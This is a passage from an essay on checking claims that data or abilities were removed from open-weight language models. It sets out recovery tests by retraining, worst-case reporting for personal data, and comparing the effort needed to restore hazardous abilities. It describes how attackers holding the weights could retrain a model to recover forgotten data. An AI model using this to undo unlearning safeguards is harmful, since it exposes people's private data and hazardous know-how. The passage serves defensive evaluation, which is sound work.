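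A reasonable claim might read: "We tested the 4-bit release on 600 unguessable facts from the forget set. After up to 2,000 updates on other facts from the set, it answered 2% of the 600 correctly, compared with between 1% and 3% for three models that never saw the data. Its general test score fell by one point." This is less satisfying than saying the data was "deleted", but another laboratory could check every part of it.

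### Personal data and abilities

What a deletion claim must show depends on what the developers removed. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representations and true forgetting, meaning equivalence to a model retrained without the data. They consider weakened representations the minimum for memorized personal data and true forgetting the minimum for hazardous knowledge. They conclude that no method they reviewed reliably achieves true forgetting.

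Their standard for personal data looks too low when the weights are public. Harm is done if one person recovers a phone number once, and anyone with the weights can try retraining. Average recovery is also a poor measure for personal data, because a rate of 2% may be excellent for a whole forget set but doesn't protect the person whose address is in the 2%, and no one can identify that person in advance from the access score. Anyone claiming to have deleted personal data should therefore report the worst cases as well as the average, and test each person's record where the number of people allows it. These claims are easier to check in one respect, because held-out recovery is conclusive for something as hard to guess as a phone number.

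An ability such as designing a pathogen can't be tested as a list of independent answers, because retraining on some problems teaches a model to solve others. Success on held-out problems therefore doesn't prove that anything survived unlearning, since a model that never had the ability could acquire it from the same data. A more useful test compares the examples and computation needed to restore the ability with what a never-trained reference model needs to learn it. A developer might claim, for instance, that restoring half of the lost score takes at least 90% of the examples and computation that the reference required. Even if the unlearned model needs as much retraining as the reference, that may not be enough to stop an attacker. It depends on how much related knowledge the model has kept and how easily an attacker can get the training data.
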